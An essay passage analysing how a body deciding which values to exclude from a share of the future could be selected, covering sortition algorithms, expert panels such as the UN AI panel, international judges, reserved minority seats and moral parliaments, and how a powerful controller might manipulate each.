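The program that makes the draw also affects each volunteer's chance of a seat. Older programs added people one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues found that the Sortition Foundation's old program gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat in nine of the ten assemblies. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, works out everyone's chances before it draws. It makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas permit, then the second lowest, and so on. With LEXIMIN, the volunteer with the lowest chance in each assembly had between 26 and 65 percent of the chance that an equal lottery would have given her.

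Any selection program that corrects a lopsided pool of volunteers also rewards lying, because it must give scarce kinds of people better odds. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy, with eight seats for people who are more concerned about the climate and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8 in 96 chance of a seat, about 8 percent. If she claims to be less concerned, she is one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 percent. If she gets in, her side has nine of the ten seats, and nobody can check what she really thinks. LEXIMIN is especially vulnerable, because in some pools a single liar can guarantee herself a seat.

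*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) proposes a compromise. An earlier rule, Minimax, kept the highest chance of selection as low as possible, which left volunteers little to gain by lying but often gave honest ones no chance. The new rule, Goldilocks, minimizes the sum of two ratios, the highest chance to the average and the average to the lowest. In seven of nine real datasets, it came within 10 percent of the best possible result for both the highest and the lowest chance. In four of the nine, however, the quotas were so tight that any selection program had to guarantee at least one volunteer a seat.

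Baharav and Flanigan have only anecdotes from organisers about how people lie. In these anecdotes, liars mostly claim to belong to marginalised groups, which is hard to check, and they seem to act alone. Baharav and Flanigan add that this may change if sortition becomes more politically important. A body that decides who gets a share of the future would attract organised liars from the start.

The body would also attract people who want to know early who will sit on it. LEXIMIN and similar programs choose among relatively few of the possible panels. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Redrawing whole panels at random until one met the quotas would also do this, but it would take far too long. The paper's program gets the same result quickly enough to work on 78 of 86 real selection problems. It makes the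 outcome as unpredictable as the quotas allow, so a briber has less time to prepare, and it leaves the organisers no discretion except over the quotas. A controller that wrote the quotas could still leave religion out of them.

Even a well-chosen panel can change before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. They found that young people, indigenous people, racial minorities and people with little education dropped out more often than others. Some people never get an invitation letter, and in the discussion with Hennig and colleagues, the political scientist Sonia Bussu mentioned homeless people, immigrants and people in transit as examples.

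### Seats for small minorities

Suppose service is compulsory and the draw is fair. If a minority makes up a share p of humanity, the probability that a body of n people includes none of its members is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Minority's share of humanity | Missing from a jury of 12 | Missing from a body of 150 | Missing from a body of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (about 320 million people) | 61% | 0.2% | practically never |
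| 1% (about 80 million) | 89% | 22% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% (about 8 million) | 99% | 86% | 37% |

The tradition in case A is therefore almost certain to have a member in a body of 150, while a faith with eight million followers would usually have none. A larger body would be more likely to include small faiths, but Bagg notes that a fully representative sample usually has to number in the thousands, which makes real deliberation difficult.

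Small bodies can also misrepresent the size of a majority. Suppose that 60 percent of humanity, after hearing the arguments, would vote to exclude some tradition. This is less than the required two thirds, so a vote of everyone would spare it. A random body of 150 would exclude it about 6 percent of the time, and a jury of 12, where eight votes are enough, would do so 44 percent of the time. If the controller could bring the same case before a new body of 150 every year, it would have a better than even chance of winning at least once within fifteen years, so the rules would have to limit repeat attempts.

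### The Global Assembly of 2021

Organisers have tried choosing members by lot from the whole world. *Pioneering worldwide citizens' assembly to guide world leaders on climate*, a Helsinki Times text supplied by one of the host organisations, describes the Global Assembly, whose 100 members first met on 7 October 2021. Sixty came from Asia and 17 from Africa, half were women, and 70 earned 10 dollars a day or less. Members received money, technical help and translation.

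The lottery picked 100 points on a map rather than individual people, taking land area and population density into account. One point fell near Cologne, where recruiters found candidates on the street and through chains of phone calls. An algorithm then chose among the candidates to match the world's population by age, gender, education, literacy and opinion on climate change. This is a sensible way to reach people who are on no register, but it gives local recruiters a lot of influence over who becomes a candidate. A controller would only have to win over the recruiters at enough of the 100 points.

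A coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations ran the assembly. The Scottish government and the European Climate Foundation funded it, and the United Kingdom and the UN supported it. The members were to draft a list of climate priorities and present it at COP26, the UN climate conference that opened in Glasgow on 31 October, where only governments could adopt anything. The assembly is therefore good evidence that 100 people from all over the world can meet and deliberate, but hardly any evidence of how they would behave if a very powerful party stood to lose from their decision.

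### Accountability and facilitators

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks government by lot is undemocratic. In the discussion with Hennig and colleagues, she argued that it empowers a tiny number of people and asks everyone else to defer to them blindly, with no way to hold them to account or shape their agenda. She also doubts that it would work. A climate policy, for example, succeeds only if millions of people change how they live, and they won't do that just because a few strangers spent two weeks learning about the issue. She supports citizens' assemblies that help the public make up its own mind.

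Bagg, who spoke after her, doubted that either elections or lotteries carry out the popular will, if there is such a thing, and valued both as obstacles to powerful groups. A further answer, specific to exclusion rulings, is that accountability protects people whom most voters care about. A member who spared an unpopular tradition might lose her seat at the next election, and a controller with money for campaigns could make sure she did. Lafont's practical objection is harder to answer. Followers of a tradition that loses its share of the future because 100 strangers voted against it are very unlikely to accept the result, so the ruling would need a strong enforcer.

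Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick, two political scientists, argue that capture would come after the draw instead of before it. In their view, as *Constituency Juries* describes it, lobbyists would target the new members, who would have no election to fear if they gave in, and shorter terms would make members more dependent on the officials who brief them. Guerrero's answer is to put firewalls between members and lobbyists and to pay members very well. *Constituency Juries* questions whether this would work, since similar measures have had mixed results with elected politicians. The worry is smaller for a jury that disbands after one case, because the controller would have only days to win over most of its members.

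The philosopher Lachlan Umbers worries more about the staff. Bagg reports that Umbers expects the facilitators of a random legislature to become extremely powerful, so that anyone with a concentrated interest would make extraordinary efforts to capture them. Bagg would let opposing advocates supply the information, which takes away much of the facilitators' power. But the advocates would not be equals in a dispute with the controller, which could have the strongest AI in the world prepare its case. The 150 members of a global body might also speak fifty languages, so they would hear every argument through an interpreter. The obvious choice of interpreter would be an AI system, which the controller might well own.

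### Both cases before a random body

In case A, the controller needs 100 of 150 votes to force the ruling, and it can't start seeking them until after the draw, from people it has never heard of. The body will probably include several followers of the tradition (there is a 94 percent chance of at least three), who can answer false claims about it in person. But they need about 45 other members to help them block the ruling, and if most of humanity is indifferent to the tradition or dislikes it, most members will feel the same way.

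In case B, the controller needs 51 votes to block a ruling. Very few people chosen at random would want minds tormented for somebody's amusement, so the controller might start with one supporter or none and have to win over about fifty strangers. With votes by population, the support of two governments could have been enough. If AIs could enter the lottery, the controller could also win seats by copying them. It would need a little over four billion copies to expect to block a ruling, the same as with votes by population.

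The controller's most promising defence in case B is to claim that its minds only imitate pain. If the rule requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a conscientious member who isn't sure has to vote against exclusion. The same strict standard of proof would be the tradition's best protection in case A, where the controller would have to prove a false accusation. With a looser standard, the body could stop more cruelty, but it could also exclude more harmless people by mistake.

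## Panels of experts

Instead of drawing jurors' names at random, the founders of the body could appoint experts on minds, moral arguments and persecuted minorities, and let them vote on exclusion rulings. Such specialists might be able to tell real pain from imitated pain. A jury that can't may have to let the controller's minds go on suffering.

Whether a set of values leads to grave harm is partly a question of fact. Somebody has to know what evidence there is that a program feels anything, how children from closed communities fare as adults, or whether a scripture means what its enemies claim. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports a UN panel's finding that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new AI models.

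Experts also have practice in argument. A good judge or philosopher has spent years looking for the missing step in arguments that sound convincing, which would help against a controller with excellent lawyers. Experts also risk their reputations in a way that jurors don't, because a professor who signs an absurd ruling has to face her colleagues. Several countries already trust senior judges with a similar power to ban political parties.

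### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Besides knowing the facts, members must judge how bad a harm is and whether it justifies taking away a group's share. The philosopher Peter Singer defended the idea that people can be experts in such judgments in his 1972 article *Moral Experts*. A. J. Ayer and other philosophers had denied that their profession had any special standing to tell people what to do. Singer answered that to reach a sound moral view, one has to collect information, assess it, combine it with moral principles and watch for one's own bias. He argued that someone who understands moral concepts, can spot a bad argument and has plenty of time to think should get this right more often than someone with no training and little time.

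David Archard disagreed in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He rejects the usual objections, such as that philosophers disagree too much or that nobody can identify the experts. He objects instead that modern philosophers anchor their theories in common-sense morality. If a theory implies, for example, that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save five with his organs, most philosophers count this against the theory. But ordinary people already have a command of common-sense morality, so philosophers who rely on it can't claim to know better. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise in developing a full set of moral judgments, but he thinks that even then they shouldn't want other people to defer to them, because deference would undermine autonomy and democracy.

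Archard is persuasive about the clearest exclusions, since nobody needs to be an expert to know that tormenting minds for fun is wrong. Singer is more persuasive where common sense offers little guidance, for instance if a group makes a billion copies of a mind and deletes them every evening. Unfortunately, experts would also disagree most about those cases, and common sense couldn't settle who was right.

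### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

If training improves moral judgment, philosophers should at least be less easily swayed by things that don't matter, like the order in which they hear two cases. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, nearly all of them American.

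Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half of them also got instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

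Of the participants who read Switch before Push, 24 percent gave the two actions the same rating, compared with 45 percent of those who read Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that philosophers were less affected by the order than other academics, or that the instructions and the delay reduced the effect. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The order made a larger difference among the specialists, but the gap between them and the other philosophers was not statistically significant.

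Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, and 32 percent did when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

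Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found similar order effects in an earlier experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). In that experiment, the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Their later study did not reproduce this for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. About 60 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine whichever case they had read first.

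These experiments suggest that philosophers are no better than a jury in this respect, but not that they are worse. They also measured quick judgments. Participants typically spent 49 seconds on the first trolley case, or 98 seconds if they were told to reflect. Members of a panel would have months to deliberate and colleagues who object. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit they are still inclined to think that enough expertise would help, though they have found no evidence that it does.

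Still, whoever arranges the panel's hearings could influence its rulings. In case A, the controller would want members to hear about the harmless tradition right after a vicious group with similar-sounding doctrines. As an easy partial remedy, the body could draw the order of cases by lot and give every member each side's description of the values.

### Judges and their own states

International judges are probably the closest existing model for an expert panel with binding powers. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has 15 permanent judges, each from a different country. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench can appoint an ad hoc judge for its case. The court's statute requires all judges, including ad hoc ones, to be impartial.

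*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) analysed the court's cases since 1946. Judges voted for the state they came from, or the one that had appointed them, about 90 percent of the time. When their own state wasn't involved, they tended to favour states similar to it, above all in wealth but also in culture and political system.

Ma and Guo (2017) repeated the exercise for later years in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, looking at the 18 cases between 2005 and 2016 in which judges voted on the substance. Of the 35 judges whose own state was a party, 31 voted for it, while the other judges split almost evenly between the two sides. The four who voted against their own state did so only when every other judge did too.

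The evidence about similar states is more mixed. Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth or democracy. They report that judges favour states that share their country's main language, but the evidence is thin. Such states won 11 of 14 judges' votes when they were defending, but only 7 of 16 when they had brought the case. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, analysed all the court's divided votes up to January 2023 and found a clearer political pattern. The judges split mainly between pro-Western and anti-Western positions, as their governments do in the General Assembly, and a government's voting record there helps to predict how its judge will vote.

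All of this can happen without bribery, because a state that chooses a judge after the dispute has begun will naturally look for a lawyer who already agrees with it, and 33 of Ma and Guo's 35 judges were ad hoc judges chosen in this way. Ma and Guo cite an older study by Il Ro Suh in which about 91 percent of ad hoc judges voted for the state that appointed them, compared with about 70 percent of permanent judges. Much of the apparent loyalty may therefore be selection, although 70 percent is still high for judges who are supposed to be impartial.

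At the ICJ both sides normally have a judge, so the two partisan votes cancel out. The scattered tradition in case A has no state to appoint a judge for it. If the controller were a government, it would have at least one friendly vote, and Dyevre's evidence suggests that judges from allied countries would lean the same way.

### The UN's panel on AI

Since selection matters so much, it is worth following an actual selection from start to finish. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members and publishes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can't make rules for anyone. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out how to appoint it:

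1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria. People apply, and governments can nominate candidates. Every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality.
2. The Secretary-General recommends 40 names, chosen for expertise, range of disciplines, and balance of geography and gender. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.
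3. The General Assembly appoints the members for three years.

A June draft from the United Nations (2025) limited how many members could share a nationality, but not how many could share an affiliation. The affiliation limit added later is important for resisting a company's influence, because a company could easily find employees of 20 nationalities.

The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN agencies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The *FAQ* says the same three agencies provide the panel's secretariat, but that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and the UN doesn't review the findings.

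On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Her government also disliked the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. Two of the 40 were American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so doubts about one nominee were unlikely to defeat it.

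This procedure has an advantage over the UN's NGO committee, where a single government can hold up an applicant for years by asking questions. But the important choice happens before any government votes. By the time the list reached the Assembly, the Secretary-General and his officials had turned down more than 98 percent of the applicants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the fragile balance that such bodies need between scientific freedom and political legitimacy. An almost unanimous vote on such a list provides legitimacy but does little to check the person who drew it up.

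The limit on affiliation also doesn't cover donors. The Assembly's resolution invites companies and foundations to support the panel with voluntary contributions, which must be public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. They add that this isn't evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

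AI companies had been involved earlier. A temporary advisory body proposed the panel in 2024, and the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists a Google executive as the body's co-chair and executives of Microsoft and OpenAI among its members. Virginia Dignum, one of the panel's critics, was also a member. The executives were experts by any ordinary standard. A controller could get a seat in the same way on the group that first designs the body that makes exclusion rulings.

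### A panel that a company built for itself

Meta's Oversight Board is an example of a powerful party setting up its own judges. Facebook, as Meta was then called, created the board to review its decisions about which posts to remove. It wrote the board's charter in 2019 and put 130 million dollars into a trust to fund the board.

The company chose four co-chairs, who then worked with it to choose the other members. The trustees, whom the company had selected, formally appointed those members. The first 20 members, announced in May 2020, included a former prime minister of Denmark and a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. For later vacancies, a committee of the board proposes candidates and the trustees appoint them. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions about posts.

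Under the charter, Meta must carry out the board's decision on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations but can reject them. In 2023, for example, the board ruled on a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. The board ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta took the video down but refused to suspend him.

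On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct, for example by allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Meta didn't need the board's consent for the changes. In April, when the new rules had been in force for more than three months, the board criticised the company for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure, and asked it to assess their effects on human rights.

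The board has often overruled Meta, which suggests that respected people with secure seats will decide against the company that selected and pays them. But a company that controls the rules can lose individual cases without giving up much. Similarly, a controller could accept an independent panel's verdict on every set of values and still keep control by rewriting the definition of cruelty that the panel applies.

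### Forty honest experts

The decisive weakness of expert panels is that whoever appoints the members is free to choose among many people who look equally qualified. Nobody can check a moral expert's past rulings the way someone hiring an engineer can check whether her bridges stayed up, so appointers have to go by degrees, publications, prizes and the opinions of colleagues. Archard may be right that the lack of such a check doesn't prove there are no moral experts.

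Suppose all 2,600 applicants to the UN panel had been well qualified, and 5 percent of them, or 130 people, held some view that suited the controller. A fair draw for the 40 seats would give them about two. Someone who wanted to favour them could give them all 40 seats and still respect the limit of two per nationality, as long as those chosen came from at least 20 countries.

With a quota of two thirds, the controller in case B needs 14 of the 40 votes to block the exclusion of its cruel values. It can get them without finding any experts who enjoy cruelty, if 14 members sincerely believe that no computer program can feel anything, which is a respectable position in philosophy and neuroscience. Those members would have no conflicts of interest to disclose and could defend their votes well.

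If the controller has no say in appointments, experts should do better than a randomly selected body in case B, because they can examine the disputed minds rather than only hear lawyers argue about them. But to do so they would need the controller's permission, and probably its data. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel warned about safety assessments by AI developers and then itself relied heavily on developers' evidence. The people who know the most about the controller's systems may be its former employees, hope to work for it, or consult its AI before they vote.

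To force the exclusion of the harmless tradition in case A, the controller needs 27 votes, and it could look for experts who think that eating meat, or teaching religion to small children, is a grave harm. If the controller can't influence the appointments, the tradition gains something from facing experts, who will ask for evidence and may not want their names on a baseless ruling. However, experts' concern for their reputation only protects groups that their colleagues respect. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a psychiatrist who disagreed in the 1950s risked her standing. The tradition also can't count on having a member on the panel. Even if experts mirrored humanity, its 4 percent would amount to one or two of the 40, and a faith with few professors would probably have none.

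The body could draw its experts by lot from everyone who qualified. If 5 percent of the pool doubted that programs can feel, the chance that they would get the 14 of 40 seats needed to block a ruling would be almost zero. But the founders would still have to decide who qualifies. Neuroscientists, theologians, human rights lawyers and AI engineers could all claim to, and the common opinions differ from one profession to another. If the eligibility rules raised the doubters to a third of the pool, they would get at least 14 seats in nearly half of all draws. A controller with only a little influence over the body would do best to use it on those rules.

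## Guaranteed seats for minority traditions

States would give the tradition in case A no seat of its own, and an expert panel might easily include no one from it. The founders could fix this by reserving seats for minority traditions, as several countries do for religious or ethnic groups.

The case for guaranteed seats is stronger on this body than in an ordinary parliament, because an exclusion ruling could be permanent. A small tradition's followers are too few to block a ruling, so they need to be heard before the vote. Members who have never met one of them may not notice that a draft rule against cruelty also covers a harmless rite.

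### Power sharing and descriptive representation

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known case for protecting groups in this way. His theory of power sharing is meant for countries where religion or ethnicity decides most votes, so that the same people would lose every time. Stojanović (2018) summarises the model in *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes*. All significant groups share in the government, and seats and public jobs go to groups in proportion to their size. Minorities can veto decisions on matters vital to them, and each group runs some of its own affairs. Giving every group its own share of the future would be the same kind of self-rule on a very large scale.

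Lijphart's critics prefer to reward moderation through electoral rules that make politicians seek votes outside their own group, so that moderates from several groups form a majority together (Horowitz 2014). That could work for a tradition whose votes politicians need, but the tradition would still depend on friendly outsiders, as it does when states hold the seats.

Friendly outsiders may also not know enough to represent a group well. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, gives a contingent yes and names four contexts in which disadvantaged groups gain from descriptive representation, that is, from having representatives who share their characteristics or experiences. If a group mistrusts outsiders, it communicates better with one of its own members. If its interests on some issue are "uncrystallized", meaning nobody has worked out what the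 group needs, a representative from the group can draw on her own experience. If others have long ruled the group, its members' presence shows that they are able to rule. And if the group doesn't regard the institution as legitimate, their presence can help the group accept it.

A persecuted religion could easily meet all four conditions. The second is especially relevant because no religion has had much time to work out what it needs from a galaxy. One seat may be too few. Mansbridge's *Contingent Yes Revisited* gives the example of the Black Maternal Health Caucus in the US Congress, whose new ideas depended on several Black women being present and talking to one another.

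In *Exclusion by Design*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo ask how her argument changes when people in power exclude a group on purpose, as they think Republican leaders in the United States do with women and people of colour. A body that has to resist a controller should plan for deliberate exclusion. Its founding rules would have to guarantee the seats, since nobody could count on the controller to fill them willingly.

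### The moral parliament

The nearest model in philosophy was designed for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it, and she does what the parliament would decide. Bostrom (2009) sketched the model, and Newberry and Ord (2021) worked it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

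Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 percent to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to a plain ban on pork. If she followed the view she finds most likely, she would order the pie, although she is 60 percent sure that this is wrong. In the parliament, delegates for each view bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small party can then spoil the result for a large one, so every party has a reason to look for an option that none of them strongly opposes. Newberry and Ord think Kira's delegates would probably settle on the curry.

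They add a trick to keep unpopular options from winning by luck. The delegates expect a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. Real members would soon notice, so a real body would have to hold the lottery. If everyone else voted to exclude the tradition in case A, it would still have a 4 percent chance of survival, so its supporters would have something to trade. Cruel values would benefit too. If their supporters had 1 percent of the seats, the other members would have to accept a 1 percent risk of letting the cruelty continue, or offer the supporters something in return for voting against it.

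Allotting seats by credence is more promising. Suppose the tradition's followers are certain of it, and everyone else gives it a 5 percent chance of being right. Humanity's average credence in it is then 8.8 percent, more than twice the tradition's share of the population. Cruelty for amusement would get almost no seats, because even people who enjoy it rarely think it is morally right. No other method considered so far favours the tradition over the cruel controller without someone having to judge them. But people would have to report their credences honestly, and nobody could check whether they did.

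Moral parliaments, like real ones, can also be manipulated by whoever sets the order of votes. Suppose members are choosing between a narrow, a medium and a broad definition of cruelty. One third rank them in that order, one third prefer medium, then broad, then narrow, and one third prefer broad, then narrow, then medium. Two thirds of the members then prefer narrow to medium, two thirds prefer medium to broad, and two thirds prefer broad to narrow. If they vote on two definitions at a time, the one the chair introduces last will win. A controller that wanted the broad definition would only have to capture the chair, even if every vote required a two-thirds majority.

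### Reserved seats in practice

Lebanon reserves every seat in its parliament for a religious group. In Stojanović's account, Christians and Muslims have 64 seats each. Sunnis and Shi'ites each have 27 of the Muslim seats, Druze have eight and Alawites two. Maronites have 34 of the Christian seats, Greek Orthodox 14, Greek Catholics eight and Armenian Orthodox five, while Armenian Catholics, Protestants and "other" Christians have one each. The president must be a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker a Shi'ite. This system gives small communities a voice, but only 11 of the 18 sects that Lebanese law recognises have seats, and Jews are among the seven that do not.

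Bosnia and Herzegovina's House of Peoples, the second chamber of its parliament, has 15 members: five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) quotes the rules, which come from the 1995 peace agreement. Every law needs the House's approval. If three of one people's five delegates declare that a proposal would destroy their people's vital interest, it can pass only with a majority of each people's delegates. If another people's delegates object to the declaration, a joint commission of three has five days to settle the matter before it goes to the Constitutional Court, which checks whether the procedure was regular. Three delegates from the same people can also stop all business by not attending, because the House can't meet without at least three members from each people.

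The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues is closer to a world body for minority traditions. Under *Establishment of a UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues* (2000), a resolution of the Economic and Social Council, it has 16 members who serve for three years and can serve a second term. The Council elects eight of them from government nominees. Its president appoints the other eight after broad consultation with indigenous organisations and formal consultation with the Council's regional groups of states. The Forum works by consensus and only gives advice.

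### People on no list

Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish. Both had held prominent public posts in Bosnia, and Finci was its ambassador to Switzerland. Neither could stand for the House of Peoples or the three-member presidency, because neither would declare himself a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb. They took their country to the European Court of Human Rights.

The government answered that the rules had ended one of the most destructive wars in recent European history, and that Bosnia wasn't ready for simple majority rule. The court accepted that peace had required the consent of the three warring peoples. It said this could explain, "without necessarily justifying", why nobody represented Roma or Jews at the negotiations. But by 2009 the country had a single army and was moving towards the European Union, and power sharing didn't require shutting other people out completely. The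 judges found the rules for the House discriminatory by 14 votes to 3, and those for the presidency by 16 to 1.

In the 2013 census, 3.7 percent of Bosnians belonged to none of the three peoples, almost the same share as the tradition in case A has of humanity. Some were Roma or Jews, while others called themselves Bosnians or refused to answer. Azra Zornić, who wanted to be simply a citizen, won a similar case in 2014, when the rules still hadn't changed. The office of the international official who oversees the peace agreement has since published an appeal titled *Authorities must end shameful and severe violation of the principle of equality*.

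The founders of a body on exclusions would face the same difficulty when listing the traditions that get guaranteed seats. Peacemakers choose the groups with armies. Founders dividing the future's resources might choose the groups with money, lawyers or friends in AI companies, which are the groups least in need of protection.

A deeper problem with the list is that it is circular. The body is meant to decide which values are bad enough to get no share of the future, but whoever writes the list must first decide which values are acceptable enough to get a vote. Including a group that tortures minds would let it vote on its own exclusion. But leaving it out would mean judging it without a hearing, and the same could happen to a harmless sect that looks cruel to outsiders.

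Newberry and Ord can avoid this problem because their parliament takes a person's credences as given. John, who wants a real moral parliament, avoids it by giving everyone's moral theories a seat. A body that has to decide who its members are and which values to exclude can't take either approach.

### Splitting and inventing traditions

Suppose three traditions have five seats each on a body of 15, as in Bosnia, and a ruling needs ten votes. Blocking a ruling takes six votes, so no tradition can do it alone. One tradition then claims that it has always been three, and the body redivides its seats among five traditions, three each. The three successors now have nine seats between them, while the other two traditions have fallen from five seats to three each. Voting together, the successors can block any ruling, and they need only one more vote to exclude anyone they choose.

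The jump is smaller when there are more traditions. If 15 traditions have one seat each and the body adds seats for new ones, a tradition that splits into three goes from one seat in 15 to three in 17. But a controller could invent more traditions. With eight invented traditions it could block any ruling, and with 30 it could pass one without help. The owner of the best AI could do this easily, because the AI could write the scriptures, the commentaries and a plausible history of persecution in an afternoon. Finding followers would take longer if they had to be human.

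To address a related problem in voting theory, the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test in 1987 called independence of clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule passes if adding a clone of a candidate never changes whether the winner comes from that group of clones or, if not, which other candidate wins.

Suppose each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below her. Three voters prefer Ann to Bob and two prefer Bob to Ann, so Ann wins by three points to two. Bob's side then nominates his brother, whom everyone ranks just below Bob. Ann now gets two points from each of her three voters, for a total of six. Bob gets one point from each of those voters and two from each of his own, for a total of seven, so he wins even though nobody has changed their mind about him or Ann. Giving each tradition one seat also rewards adding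 near-duplicates, though Tideman's test was about candidates and applying it to seats is an inference.

Allocating seats in proportion to followers would remove the reward for splitting a tradition into several. Newberry and Ord make the same point about their delegates, noting that it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten varieties of it have nine each. But proportional allocation would also remove the special protection that reserved seats were meant to give, since a faith with eight million followers would get one seat in a thousand.

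If a small tradition gets more seats per follower than a large one, the large one can gain seats by splitting into small groups. No formula can prevent this, so someone would need the power to refuse to recognise the new groups. That person would again be deciding which traditions belong on the list, and would have to tell strategic splits from sincere schisms, which are common in religions.

### Who speaks for a tradition

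Even a tradition with a guaranteed seat can lose control of it, because people outside the tradition may have a large say in who fills it. In Bosnia's presidential elections, voters in one half of the country can choose whether to vote for the Bosniak or the Croat seat, and Bosniaks there far outnumber Croats. When Željko Komšić, a Croat, won the Croat seat in 2018, the main Croat party complained that Bosniaks had elected him, though he had broken no rule.

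Politicians from the majority can also claim to belong to the minority. Burundi's constitution gives Tutsis, who are about 14 percent of the population, 40 percent of the main seats in the National Assembly. Stojanović reports that some Hutu politicians have run as Tutsis to benefit from the quota. Most people knew, but nobody had a legal way to stop it.

Governments have a large role in the UN Forum by design. UN DESA's *ECOSOC Elections of Government Nominated PFII Members 2023–2025* (2022) lists the members they nominated, who came from Burundi, Namibia, Iran, China, Ukraine, Chile, Denmark and the United States. The indigenous nominees represent seven regions of the world, as Docip's *Permanent Forum* explains, but a diplomat, the president of the Economic and Social Council, makes the final choice. In a letter of June 2025 about the latest eight, the president (2025) refers to "my decision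 to appoint" them. All 16 members serve as independent experts, and the selection process is no evidence that any of them takes instructions from a government. But because the Forum works by consensus, a single member who did so could hold up its decisions.

Letting the followers elect their own spokesperson would be better, although most religions don't choose their leaders that way and some would refuse. An election wouldn't stop a controller from bribing or threatening the winner. A captured spokesperson may be worse than none, because if she tells the other members that her faith can accept a ruling, they will vote for it with a clear conscience.

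### Seats without a fixed list

A list also preserves the divisions that existed when it was written. Lebanon's constitution calls its religious quotas provisional and makes ending them an essential goal. Yet almost three decades after the 1989 peace agreement, Stojanović thought they were very unlikely to end, which is unsurprising because the politicians who would have to abolish the quotas owe their seats to them. Quotas can even strengthen the old divisions. In Northern Ireland's Assembly, members who register as neither nationalist nor unionist count for less in some important votes, so voters have a reason to vote for one of the two camps.

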